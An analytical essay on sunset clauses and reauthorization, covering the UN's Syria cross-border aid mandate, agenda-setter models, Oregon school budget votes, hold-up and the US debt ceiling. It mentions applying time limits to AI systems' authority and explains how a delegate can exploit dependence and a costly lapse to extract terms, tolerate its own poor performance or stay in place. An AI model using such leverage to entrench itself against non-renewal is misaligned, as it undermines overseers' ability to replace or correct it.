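# Renewing time-limited authority when letting it lapse would cause a crisis

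## What time-limited authority is and how renewal becomes a formality

Time-limited authority is power that a legislature or another public body grants for a fixed term, so that the body must later decide whether to continue it. A sunset clause sets the end date. Reauthorization is the decision to continue the authority past that date, and without it the authority lapses. Governments have put time limits on surveillance powers, pandemic restrictions and tax cuts, and they could do the same with authority they give to AI systems. A time limit works only if the renewing body can refuse to renew. When many people depend on what the power makes possible, refusing can risk a crisis, and renewal may become a formality.

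The UN Security Council faced a choice of this kind on 12 July 2022. Since 2014 it had authorized UN agencies to bring aid across Syria's borders into areas outside government control, without the government's consent. Most members wanted to renew it for twelve months. Russia vetoed their draft on 8 July, a competing draft failed the same day, and the authorization ran out at midnight on 10 July. The Council then voted on a six-month renewal for a single border crossing, Bab al-Hawa. The British delegate told the Council that 4.1 million people in north-west Syria needed aid and that 2.4 million of them relied solely on the cross-border operation.

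Twelve members voted for the text, none voted against, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Renews Cross-Border Aid Operations into Syria’s North-West for Six Months* (2022), the American delegate complained that one member had taken the Council "hostage" and said the United States had let the text through because aid workers thought a temporary extension "better than nothing". Any of the three abstainers could have vetoed the text, but a veto would have left the operation with no authorization.

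### What the second decision is for

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that a temporary law differs in form from a permanent one only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The temporary law ends, while the permanent one continues. This matters because passing anything through a legislature is hard. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for an expiry date on a tax law because, without one, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

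Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations in *Federalist 26*. He argued that Congress would have to reconsider whether to keep an army and vote in front of its constituents, which would give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm. Gersen adds that legislators who respond to a newly recognized risk, as they did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, are likely to get things wrong the first time, and an expiry date gives them a set time to apply what they have since learned. When the first judgment is probably right, permanent legislation has the advantage. An expiry date also gives part of the decision to whichever majority holds the seats when the term ends.

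Sunset clauses are also used tactically to help contentious bills pass, a use for which Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, borrow the phrase "spoonful of sugar". Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, explain why both sides accept the clause. Opponents get a second chance to contest the law, with the burden of persuasion on those who want to renew it. Supporters expect that a smooth trial will help their case and that people who have come to rely on the law will support renewal.

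Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunsets make people more willing to support a law. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read a proposed law with no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or a sunset that depended on an evaluation, and they also varied the law's political slant. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They raised liberals' support for conservative laws but had no matching effect on conservatives. Legislators trading votes may behave differently from members of the public reading short descriptions. Still, some people evidently soften their opposition in exchange for an expiry date, which benefits them only if the later decision on renewal is open.

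The value of a time-limited law depends heavily on what everyone expects to happen at the deadline. Gersen values a law that yields a benefit v each year, with later years discounted by a factor δ, at v/(1 − δ) if it lasts forever. With δ = 0.9, that comes to 10v. A five-year law that is certain to end is worth v(1 − δ⁵)/(1 − δ), or about 4.1v. If supporters see a 90 percent chance that the legislature will make the law permanent after year five, that adds 0.9 × δ⁵ × 10v, for a total of about 9.4v. The time limit then reduces the law's value by about 6 percent, although opponents believed it had cut the value by more than half.

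Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that the second decision is worth having in most cases. Congress polices its own procedures, so it can escape any restraint that a sunset imposes, and pressure from interest groups often keeps members from acting on what they have learned. Members can also use each threat of expiry to extract favors from those groups, and people who depend on the law cannot plan. Kysar would therefore presume against temporary laws, though less strongly for emergencies and experiments. Those are close to the cases where Gersen most favors temporary laws, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

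The experience of US states partly supports the doubters. From 1976, about half of them passed laws under which agencies would be reviewed periodically and terminated unless renewed. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, concluded that the laws had eliminated only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* gives a more favorable account of the first round of reviews, which probably did eliminate some low-value agencies. After that, agencies learned how to survive a review and the process became routine.

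### Authority, delegate and function

Three things can end when a term runs out: the authority, the delegate and the function. The authority is the legal permission. The delegate is the agency, company or AI system that does the work under that permission. The function is the work itself, such as getting food and medicine across a border in Syria. People who warn about a lapse are usually worried about losing the function, but the vote is on whether to renew the authority.

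Events in Syria separated the three a year after the "better than nothing" vote. On 11 July 2023, after the mandate (the grant of authority to perform this function) had again expired, thirteen of the fifteen Council members voted to extend it for nine months. Russia vetoed the text, and its own draft for a six-month extension received two votes. The American delegate said that nothing could replace the scope and scale of cross-border aid. The Russian delegate replied that there were other ways to help, and cited two crossings that Syria had opened itself. Both speeches are in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) recounts how Russia's earlier vetoes on cross-border aid had been negotiating moves. This veto was final, and the authority ended after nine years.

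Two days later the Syrian government gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months, and it repeated the terms in a letter to the United Nations (2023). The UN's humanitarian office accepted that this could be a lawful basis for the work but objected to the conditions, one of which barred UN staff from communicating with groups that the government called terrorist. By August the two sides had a deal to reopen the crossing (UN News, 2023). The original authority had lapsed, but the UN was still in place and within about a month had a new legal basis for the work.

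Both delegates were partly right. Aid deliveries could continue without the Council, but they resumed on different terms. The Council had created the mechanism because its members did not trust the Syrian government to distribute aid fairly, and that government now decided whether to permit deliveries. The mandate for UN monitors to check consignments at the crossing had expired too. The new permission was also limited to six months, ending in midwinter.

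As used here, an indispensable function or delegate is one whose sudden loss would do more harm than the renewing body is willing to accept. A function can be indispensable even when the delegate performing it is not. A city cannot do without water, for example, but it may well be able to replace its water company if it has time to find another. A delegate facing a renewal vote has a strong incentive to let the renewing body confuse the need for the function with the need for the delegate.

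### How dependence grows

When a power is first proposed, refusing it usually causes little disruption, because nobody has yet arranged anything around it. Refusal becomes more disruptive in steps, none of which requires bad faith.

Once a time-limited authority is in force, others start to make plans that depend on it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain legal liabilities when they share information about cyber threats with the government and with one another. Companies set up their sharing arrangements relying on that protection. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) observes that a string of short renewals and occasional lapses has left companies unsure whether they can rely on it over the long term.

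Alternatives then close, because few people will pay to keep a second route open while the first one works. In Syria the Council closed some routes itself, cutting the four crossings it had authorized in 2014 to one by 2020. That crossing has carried about 85 percent of the deliveries since the start, according to UN News. Russia and China saw the mechanism as a temporary exception that should give way to "cross-line" deliveries from government-held territory. But those deliveries had still not become the main channel in 2022, so each crossing the Council dropped made it harder to refuse to renew the last one.

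Skills also disperse, as the people who knew how to do the job another way retire, move on or go to work for the delegate. Any successor then has to start by hiring and training. Short terms do little to prevent this. The International Rescue Committee (IRC, 2023), an aid organization, warned that a six-month agreement made it hard to hire and keep staff and to procure supplies. Such uncertainty can weaken the existing delegate while nobody builds a replacement.

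A lapse does harm from the day an authority ends until a replacement is working. As a rough model, the total is the harm per day multiplied by the number of days. New users raise the harm per day, and the loss of alternatives and skills lengthens the time to replace the authority. If the harm per day doubles and the time to replace triples, a lapse does six times as much harm as it would have at the start. The expiry date stays where the drafters set it when a lapse would have done little harm, and a bare date doesn't require anyone to prepare. The reliant parties whom Underhill and Ayres expect to join the renewal campaign have also become numerous, and in practice whoever proposes to refuse renewal has to make the case.

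At that point the easiest thing to do is change the date. In February 2026 Congress renewed the cybersecurity law inside a spending act, setting a new expiry of September 30 and making no substantive changes, according to the legal blog post *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (Inside Privacy). In September the House approved another extension, to December 11. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports that extension and a security executive's complaint that short renewals are counterproductive.

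Renewal works as a ratchet when it keeps or enlarges an authority and seldom reduces it. Anti-terrorism law is the standard example. John Finn concluded from an international study, cited by Molloy and colleagues, that such laws very rarely expire. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance and policing law, after September 11. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire in December 2005, and Congress reauthorized the act several times after very limited evaluation.

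A law's survival is weak evidence that its renewal has become a formality, since a good law would also survive. Some temporary powers also lapse or shrink. In February 2007 the Canadian parliament defeated a government motion to extend investigative powers from the country's anti-terrorism law of December 2001, and they expired on 1 March. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) notes this as an exception. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending a temporary exemption from privacy rules for the voluntary detection of child sexual abuse online. They had already extended it once, in 2024, and talks on a shorter and narrower extension had failed, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The Syrian mandate shrank at its renewals. Fear of a lapse can lead to a broader or narrower authority, depending on which side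 minds the lapse less.

### What a list of votes leaves out

Twelve members of the UN Security Council voted in July 2022 to renew the authority for cross-border relief, but their speeches, recorded in *The situation in the Middle East* (2022), show how little they agreed on. Albania's delegate had wanted a longer term and voted yes "with a heavy heart". China's delegate also voted yes, and asked for a clear timetable for ending cross-border relief. India's delegate welcomed the renewal and said that such operations could not continue in perpetuity. France and the United Kingdom, which had pressed for the longer mandate, abstained, as did the United States. The tally alone is therefore a misleading guide to who most wanted the authority to continue.

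Members renew an authority on the merits when they would still choose it, on the same terms, even if they could switch to an alternative without a damaging gap. They renew it from fear of lapse when, if they could switch that easily, they would refuse or insist on different terms. Both motives can be present in one vote. Albania's delegate clearly thought the aid operation worth continuing, but accepted a six-month term only because the other outcome on offer was worse.

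Fear of a lapse is often a good reason to vote for renewal. A member who ignored 2.4 million people with no other source of aid would be deciding badly. But a member who votes for that reason is judging whether the authority is better than a sudden stop, while Hamilton's second decision was meant to settle whether the legislature would grant it today. A legislature can renew an authority at every deadline for decades without ever deciding that question.

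Anyone who drafts, renews or judges a time-limited grant of authority therefore has two problems. The first is to tell from the outside whether a renewal was a real decision or a formality, since both look the same in a tally of renewals. The second is to work out what must be ready before the expiry date so that the renewing body could still choose to let the authority lapse.

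## Working out who gains when lapse would be costly

When a legislature renews an authority because it fears a lapse, the person who wrote the renewal text usually gains. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a study of local votes on public spending, gives the standard account of how much. An official called the setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can accept or reject but cannot amend. If they reject it, they get the reversion outcome, a budget that the law fixes in advance. The setter knows what the voters prefer and wants the largest budget that will pass.

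### The proposer's advantage

The same setup fits a legislature voting on a renewal bill that someone else has drafted. Put the amount of authority on a scale from 0 (none) to 100. The legislature's ideal is m, and it dislikes any other amount more the further that amount lies from m in either direction. The reversion outcome is r, somewhere below m. The legislature then accepts a proposal x above m as long as x is no further from m than r is:

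x − m ≤ m − r, which gives x ≤ 2m − r.

Suppose the legislature's ideal is m = 40. If r = 30, rejection would leave it 10 points below that ideal, so it will accept a proposal as much as 10 points above it, or 50. If r = 0, it will accept up to 80. The proposer can get 30 points more in the second case, even though the legislature's ideal is the same. At 80, the legislature is as badly off as it would be with no authority at all, so the proposer has taken the whole benefit of renewal.

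The formula assumes that too much and too little authority are equally bad. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume this, and their result is more general. When the reversion is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget the setter can get approved, and may raise it. If the reversion is at or above that level, the setter can do no better than the reversion.

A sunset clause can therefore lead a legislature to grant more authority than it would under a permanent law. Suppose a permanent law grants 50 points of authority, 10 more than the legislature now wants. A proposer who wants 80 cannot get it, because the legislature would rather keep 50. If the law instead has a sunset clause and authority reverts to 0 when it lapses, the legislature will accept 80.

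Romer and Rosenthal raised this problem about a bill then before Congress that would have required federal programs to be reauthorized at least every five years. They argued that the bill might strengthen agencies whose programs a majority would never let end, especially if overworked committees stopped reviewing them carefully. An agency might even prefer a low reversion, meaning less funding if reauthorization failed. They suggested the motto "reculer pour mieux sauter" (step back in order to jump further) for such an agency.

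In their example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve, although on ordinary cost-benefit reasoning its condition should not affect how big the new one is. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a budget that every voter would like to cut.

A proposer who wants less authority than the legislature does can also gain. With m = 40 and r = 0, the legislature accepts anything from 0 to 80, so a proposer whose ideal is 15 can get 15. Russia was in roughly this position over aid to Syria in July 2022. It minded a lapse less than most other Security Council members did, and they settled for the shorter term it wanted.

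### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test because the reversion there depended on decisions made decades earlier. The state constitution let each school district raise taxes without voters' approval only up to a limit, which started from the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year. In many districts the limit was too low to run the schools, and in some of them schools closed for several months after voters rejected a budget.

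Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analyzed 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a reversion of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with reversions just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3 percent larger than districts just above it, after allowing for income, the tax cost to each household and the number of students per family. This is good evidence that the threat of closure mattered, but weaker evidence for a smooth relationship like 2m − r, because they assumed the threat was equally strong at every reversion below $211, and their theory gave no firm prediction for reversions above it.

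Voters also behaved as if state aid, which averaged about $229 per student and was part of the reversion, did not exist. Had they known about it, nearly all the districts would have looked safe from closure. In many places, then, the setter gained because voters overestimated the threat of closure. A delegate who persuades a legislature that a lapse would be a catastrophe has the same advantage, whether or not the claim is true.

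Voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal, and most setters then asked again for about the same amount. Sixteen resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 percent. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suspect that some opponents switched sides as closure approached.

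Better evidence comes from a rule change in Oregon. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its proposal could still spend at least as many dollars as it had the year before. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this safety net made it much harder for setters to use the reversion as a threat. Two of the three built the original model and might be expected to favor it, but differences between rich and poor districts cannot easily explain an effect that appeared when the rule changed.

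### When a threat to refuse stops being credible

Looking at a single vote leaves out how dependence on the delegate grows between renewals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delegate does 20 units more harm each year than a competent replacement would. The harm a lapse would do before a replacement is working starts at 6 units and doubles every year as dependence grows.

| Renewal vote at the end of | Lapse cost | Harm from one more year of the delegate | Harm from five more years | Is refusing cheaper? |
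|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Year 2 | 12 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Year 3 | 24 | 20 | 100 | Only over five years |
| Year 4 | 48 | 20 | 100 | Only over five years |
| Year 5 | 96 | 20 | 100 | Only over five years |
| Year 6 | 192 | 20 | 100 | No |

A legislature that looks one year ahead stops being willing to refuse renewal after year 2, but one that looks five years ahead remains willing until year 5. Elected members have reason to take the shorter view, because they would face voters soon after a lapse, while much of the harm from a bad delegate would come later.

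The delegate can also work out that, at the end of year 4, a legislature looking one year ahead will renew as long as the delegate would do less than 48 units of harm in another year. The delegate could more than double the harm it does before refusing renewal became the less harmful choice. The harm a lapse would cause therefore determines how much bad performance the legislature will tolerate.

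Putting off the decision does not help either. A legislature that renews in year 3 and refuses in year 4 suffers 20 units of harm and then a lapse cost of 48, whereas refusing in year 3 would have meant a lapse cost of 24. Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody uses the extra year to reduce the lapse cost.

The legislature might try to solve this by announcing in year 1 that it will refuse renewal in year 4 if the delegate does badly. If the delegate believed the threat, it would do better work and the legislature would never have to refuse. But in year 4, refusing would mean accepting a loss of 48 to avoid a loss of 20. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it makes sense when announced but the planner has good reason to abandon it when the date comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened. A delegate that foresees this can ignore the threat from the start. A sunset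 clause has the same weakness, because it cannot stop the legislature from voting to renew.

Expecting renewal can make a lapse more harmful. Gersen notes that people make fewer costly changes in response to a temporary law when they think the legislature is unlikely to extend it. By the same logic, people who are sure of renewal will make plans that depend on the law. A lapse would then do more harm, until the legislature has little choice but to renew. When people believe the law will expire, a lapse would do less harm, which makes the expiry date more credible.

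Procedural rules therefore only partly solve the problem. The Archbridge Institute recommends requiring an affirmative vote for every renewal and avoiding automatic extensions, so that the threat of expiry is real. In the table, those rules would guarantee a vote in year 6, but refusing renewal would still cost 192.

### Who gains when nobody prepares a replacement

On the scale of authority used earlier, the legislature's ideal is 40 and the reversion is 0. Suppose a contingency plan could keep the most important work, worth 30 points, going after a lapse. The reversion would rise to 30, and the most the legislature would accept would fall from 80 to 50. A proposer who wants as much authority as possible would lose 30 points, even if the plan cost nothing to write, and the people who know enough to write it often work for the proposer.

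The risk of a lapse does not necessarily make the proposer want a plan. Suppose the proposer values authority at its number on the scale, and the legislature refuses renewal with probability p whether or not there is a plan. The proposer's expected value is 80(1 − p) without the plan and 50(1 − p) + 30p with it. The first amount is larger whenever p is below one half, so a proposer who sees a 40 percent chance of refusal would still rather have no plan.

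The absence of a plan is still not good evidence of a scheme, because preparation costs money now and other people may get most of the benefit. Romer and Rosenthal also allow that their school superintendent may sincerely believe that a larger budget serves the community, so a sincere official has reason to leave the reversion low, just as a selfish one does.

Dependence also lets a delegate ask for better terms. In what economists call hold-up, one side makes an investment that is worth much more inside a particular relationship than outside it, and the other side then reopens the bargain. Suppose two companies each offer to run a tax office's computers for 100 a year. The government picks one and spends 60 on converting files and retraining staff. At renewal, the rival still charges 100, but switching would cost another 60, so the incumbent can ask for almost 160 for the coming year and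 still be cheaper. A delegate with a public mandate might ask for access to more data or protection from lawsuits instead of money.

A government that expects hold-up at renewal can sign a long contract that fixes the terms before it invests, but it gives up the chance to leave early. Short mandates keep that chance but give the delegate more occasions to reopen the terms. A legislature can also hold up the delegate by threatening not to renew, if the delegate has built specialized facilities and has no other customer. Whichever side could better withstand a lapse has the advantage in negotiating renewal.

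### Models in which expiry helps

Dziuda and Loeper (2010) reach a much more favorable view of sunsets in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their basic model, two parties choose between two policies over many periods. Circumstances change, so a party may want one policy in a recession and the other in a boom. The policy they last agreed on stays in force until both agree to change it.

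Each party therefore has a reason to vote against a policy it wants today. Fiscal conservatives, for example, may oppose extra spending in a recession because they expect liberals to block any cut when the economy recovers. If the parties care enough about the future, the result can be total gridlock, in which policy no longer responds to circumstances.

An automatic sunset breaks that link. The policy returns to the same default at the end of each period, whatever the parties agree now, so each can vote for what it wants today. Dziuda and Loeper prove that, over a long enough horizon and under fairly mild conditions on the parties' preferences, some fixed default gives higher total welfare than letting the last agreement stand. That default need not be the absence of the policy. They also construct an exception. When the last agreement becomes the default, a party may give way today to secure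 a better default tomorrow, which can raise total welfare if the other party cares much more about today's choice.

This result conflicts less with Romer and Rosenthal's than it seems to, because Dziuda and Loeper deliberately leave out the power to propose. Their model has only two policies, and nobody can offer an enlarged version of either. On the scale used earlier, the legislature could vote only for 40 or 0, so a proposer could not use its fear of 0 to get 80. Together, the two models suggest that expiry does the most good when the renewing body votes on a fixed text, and the most harm when one actor can rewrite the text at the deadline.

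Dziuda and Loeper also find that the parties would sometimes choose a sunset themselves, because it can win over an opponent who likes the policy now but fears being stuck with it. But if the opponent needs the policy badly enough to vote for it without a sunset, the policy's supporters will refuse to include one. Legislators asked to approve a power during an emergency may well be in that weak position.

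In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2017) compare budget spending that lapses without a new agreement with spending that continues until someone changes it, and find neither clearly better. They find that a system that uses only one of the two typically wastes opportunities over time, and that more flexible arrangements, including sunset provisions, can remove this waste.

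The law that would return after a lapse may matter most at the deadline. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the underlying permanent policy, not on the temporary policy itself. Similarly, if the legislature's ideal on the scale is 40 and a lapse would leave 10, the legislature prefers some texts to a lapse, whatever the expiring law contained. A vote to renew is therefore poor evidence that the expiring law worked well.

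According to Gersen, supporters of a short-term law need little effort to defend it in its early years, since opponents can wait for it to end, but supporters must assemble a majority again in the year it expires. Expiry dates also let one legislature take up time on a later one's calendar. Gersen cites a finding that in 1992 they significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs.

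He compares temporary laws to venture capital. Investors fund a new company in stages and can stop at each one, which gives the founder a reason to report progress honestly. A legislature gets the same benefit only if it can let the law lapse without serious harm.

Gersen's evidence suggests that Congress sometimes renews temporary measures and sometimes lets them expire. It let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, but it extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. Ending either one would hardly have caused a crisis, so these cases are a better guide to how Congress behaves when it is free to choose than when it fears a lapse.

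### Where the model fails

Romer and Rosenthal's result depends on one actor controlling what comes to a vote. If rival proposers offer 80 and 60, a legislature whose ideal is 40 will choose 60. Someone else can then offer 50, and competition pushes the text toward 40. A right to amend the bill has the same effect.

Rival proposals can make a lapse more likely when a deadline is close, as the Security Council's two failed drafts on Syria did in July 2022. Romer and Rosenthal observe that open competition can leave no stable winner, whereas a single proposer always produces a decision.

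A lone proposer who can make several attempts may get more than the one-vote formula allows. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that when members divide benefits among themselves and none of them has a veto, a proposer with enough rounds ends up at or near her favorite outcome, whatever the initial reversion outcome. The danger is smaller when the only question is how much authority to grant, because no majority will vote to go from its ideal level to a higher one. But many renewal bills also hand out money or favors, and in those cases a better reversion outcome may protect the legislature much less.

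The model also assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the legislature will accept. In practice, neither side knows precisely how much harm a lapse would do. Suppose the proposer is sure that 60 would pass and thinks 80 might. If a lapse counts as 0, asking for 80 yields more on average than asking for 60 when its chance of passing is above three-quarters. If that chance is 80 percent, the proposer asks for 80, and one time in five the authority lapses even though both sides would have preferred 60 to a lapse.

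Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, added uncertain turnout and repeated votes to their model, which then implied that a setter should start high and ask for less after each defeat. The Oregon setters mostly did not do this, so the model explains the size of their first requests better than it explains what they did next.

People can underestimate or overestimate the harm a lapse would cause. If they have never seen the function stop, they may not know who depends on it. But *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep affecting people's behavior after it expires, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. If so, the harm on the first day without the law may be smaller than its supporters predict.

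Some legislators may also gain from a crisis, because their voters reward defiance or because they expect the other party to take the blame. Suppose a lapse is worth 25 points to a member with an ideal of 40. The member then treats a reversion of 0 as if it were 25 and will accept nothing above 55. The member gets better terms if the proposer believes the threat, but makes a lapse more likely if the proposer does not. Romer and Rosenthal leave vote-trading and coalitions out of their model, so it does not cover cases where a member offers a deciding vote in exchange for something unrelated to the authority. Members of Congress have done this when the US debt limit needed raising.

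## The US debt ceiling, where failing to renew risks default

The US debt limit, often called the debt ceiling, caps the federal government's total debt, including what it owes to its own trust funds, such as Social Security's. Congress sets spending and taxes in separate laws, and the Treasury borrows to cover any shortfall. Raising the limit lets the Treasury pay for decisions Congress has already made. *Debt Limit* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates the first limits to the First World War, when Congress wanted to stop approving each new debt issue separately.

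The authority to borrow usually runs out when debt reaches a set amount, not on a set date. But since the beginning of 2013, Congress has suspended the limit eight times instead of raising it by a set sum, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Ceiling Q&A*. When a suspension ends, the limit returns and Congress has to decide again.

### From the limit to the X-date

When the debt reaches the limit, the government keeps running at first because the Treasury spends its cash and turns to "extraordinary measures", accounting steps that make room under the limit. For example, the Treasury can stop investing federal employees' retirement contributions in special Treasury securities, which count toward the limit. If it holds back $10 billion of those securities, it can borrow $10 billion more from investors. It repays the retirement fund once Congress has acted.

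The X-date is the day the Treasury's cash and extraordinary measures run out. From then on, the Treasury cannot pay every bill in full and on time. If it misses a payment on its debt, the United States is in default. The Treasury might also have to delay salaries, pensions and payments to contractors.

Nobody can predict the X-date precisely. In 2011 the Treasury announced that its borrowing authority would run out on August 2, but its internal projections showed enough cash to pay the bills until about August 11 if investors kept buying new securities as old ones matured (Treasury Office of Inspector General, 2012). The same report gave a margin of error of $30 billion for cash projections two weeks ahead.

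GAO counts 13 impasses between 2011 and 2025, meaning periods when the debt had reached the limit and Congress had not yet acted. Congress ended all 13 by raising or suspending the limit.

### What each side demanded and got

In 2011 House Republicans refused to raise the limit unless Congress cut spending by more than the increase. President Obama also wanted a deficit deal, but his "only bottom line" was an extension past the next election, into 2013 (Public Papers of the Presidents (2011)). The law of August 2 gave both sides what they had asked for. It allowed up to $2.1 trillion of new borrowing and capped part of federal spending for ten years, which was meant to save about $920 billion. In the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 1, 2011* (2011), an official who briefed colleagues on the deal estimated that only roughly $10 billion of the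 cuts would come in the first two years.

The same law assigned a committee of 12 members of Congress to find another $1.5 trillion. If they failed, automatic cuts of about $1.2 trillion would follow, half of them from defense. Congress had chosen a reversion outcome that both parties disliked so that they would agree on something better. They did not agree, and the cuts began in 2013. Unlike the threat of default, the threat of these cuts was apparently not severe enough to force a deal.

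In October 2013 Republicans wanted to defund or delay Obama's health insurance law. The government had already shut down for lack of funding, and Obama accused the House speaker, John Boehner, of seeking "concessions that don't have anything to do with the budget" (Public Papers of the Presidents (2013)). Obama refused to bargain over the debt limit. The Republicans got almost nothing beyond a requirement to check the incomes of people who claimed insurance subsidies. Congress suspended the limit until February 2014, then suspended it again without spending conditions.

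The concessions demanded for raising the debt limit grew again in 2023. House Republicans passed a bill that paired a $1.5 trillion increase with large spending cuts. President Biden asked for an increase with no conditions, then negotiated. The law enacted on June 3 suspended the limit until January 2025, capped part of federal spending for two years and extended work requirements for food aid to more adults. It also approved an unrelated gas pipeline.

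### What the standoffs cost

GAO estimated the extra first-year interest that the Treasury paid on securities it issued while investors were worried about default. The two figures in each row come from two ways of measuring that worry.

| Standoff | Days of acute market concern | Extra borrowing cost, 2024 dollars | Credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 27 | $26–27 million | Standard & Poor's cut it from AAA to AA+ in August |
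| 2013 | 23 | $23–30 million | Fitch warned of a cut but did not make one |
| 2023 | 59 | $43–89 million | Fitch cut it from AAA to AA+ in August |

Both agencies that cut the rating cited the standoffs, but also the growing debt, so the limit is only part of the explanation.

Across the eight impasses that GAO could model, the cost was between $107 million and $161 million, which is tiny for a government that now borrows about $8 billion a day. GAO had earlier estimated the 2011 cost alone at about $1.3 billion, nearly fifty times the new figure for that year, and I would not rely on either number. The new method counts only securities that were sold in the last weeks before the deal and matured on or after the X-date, and GAO warns that it may understate the effect.

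Market prices show the fear more directly. Treasury bills that mature a week apart normally pay almost the same yield, but as an X-date approached, investors demanded more for bills that matured just after it. Yields on those bills rose to more than three times the main short-term interest rate in 2011 and more than five times in 2013. That rate was close to zero, so the affected bills were still yielding only about a quarter of one percent in 2011. A money market fund told GAO that some affected bills traded only "by appointment" in 2023, because dealers would arrange a sale but would not hold the bills themselves.

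Most investors GAO interviewed had since taken steps to prepare, such as writing instructions for a default, and some lenders now permanently refuse to accept securities maturing the next day as collateral. Disruption outside the Treasury market was less evident in later impasses than in 2011 and 2013. However, after the 2013 standoff, investors told GAO that reactions to a future one might be more severe, partly because so many of them now had plans to avoid the same securities.

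### The 2025 increase and the next deadline

The limit returned in January 2025, at $36.1 trillion. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, and they put a $5 trillion increase into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. According to Axios' *New X-date gives Congress a little more time* (2025), the White House wanted to use the threat of default to get the bill passed. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that the government might run out of money in August, during the congressional recess, and Fortune (2025) observed that this date had become the effective deadline for the whole package. This put pressure on members of the president's own party. The bill became law in July, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

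On November 27, 2026, the debt subject to the limit stood at $40.62 trillion, against a limit of $41.1 trillion (Pringle (2026), *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown*). The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, expects the debt to reach the limit in February or March 2027 and puts the X-date around October (Rainey (2026), *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*). The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, has projected an X-date as late as February 2028. Democrats won the November midterm elections, so an increase in 2027 will need votes from both parties.

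### The fallback that officials kept quiet

In 2011 the Treasury considered four ways to handle a breach of the debt ceiling: selling assets, cutting every payment by the same percentage, choosing which bills to pay, and delaying payments. Its officials told the inspector general that delay was the "least harmful" of these. The Treasury would wait until it had enough cash to pay all the bills due on a given day, pay them, and then start saving for the next day's. Because the government runs a deficit, the delays would grow longer. The inspector general found that nobody had presented a final plan to the president.

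The Federal Reserve, which processes payments for the Treasury, had written procedures with it by July 31, 2011, for paying bondholders on time, according to the Fed's transcript. The Treasury would sell new securities to repay maturing ones and hold back other payments to save cash for interest. A notice to banks was ready to send. The Fed official in charge said the Treasury had approved the notice as a statement of what it would want the Fed to do.

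This fallback could have failed almost at once if investors had stayed away from the auction of new securities. On August 4 the Treasury had to repay $87 billion of maturing securities, and two days earlier it held about $54 billion in cash.

The Fed also prepared for missed payments. In *Potential Policy Responses to the Debt Ceiling*, English and Potter (2013) set out nine possible responses for the Fed's policy committee. Under five of them, the Fed would accept the affected securities at market prices on the same terms as any others. The two most drastic were to buy those securities or to swap them for unaffected ones, and English and Potter assumed the committee would reject both as too political. When the committee met that October, its members agreed that a delayed payment could still be "potentially catastrophic", according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market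 Committee* (2013).

On the 2011 call, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, gave two reasons for keeping this planning quiet. The Treasury's plans kept changing, and officials feared that open discussion would itself unsettle markets. A third reason appears in New York Fed emails that Republican staff published in the House Financial Services Committee's *The Obama Administration's Debt Ceiling Subterfuge* (2016). In one, The Fiscal Times reported, an employee complained that the Treasury "wants to maximize pressure on Congress by limiting communications about contingency planning". In another, an employee called the secrecy "crazy, counter-productive". The staff report is partisan, the committee never formally adopted it, and the emails show only how Fed employees saw the Treasury's motive.

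The motive is still plausible, because if Congress believed that bondholders would be paid, default would look less likely and holding out for concessions would look safer. The Washington Times (2016) drew this conclusion from the documents, writing that a known fallback could make a high-risk fight over spending "more palatable" to conservatives. As in the setter model, a known fallback would have reduced the administration's bargaining power.

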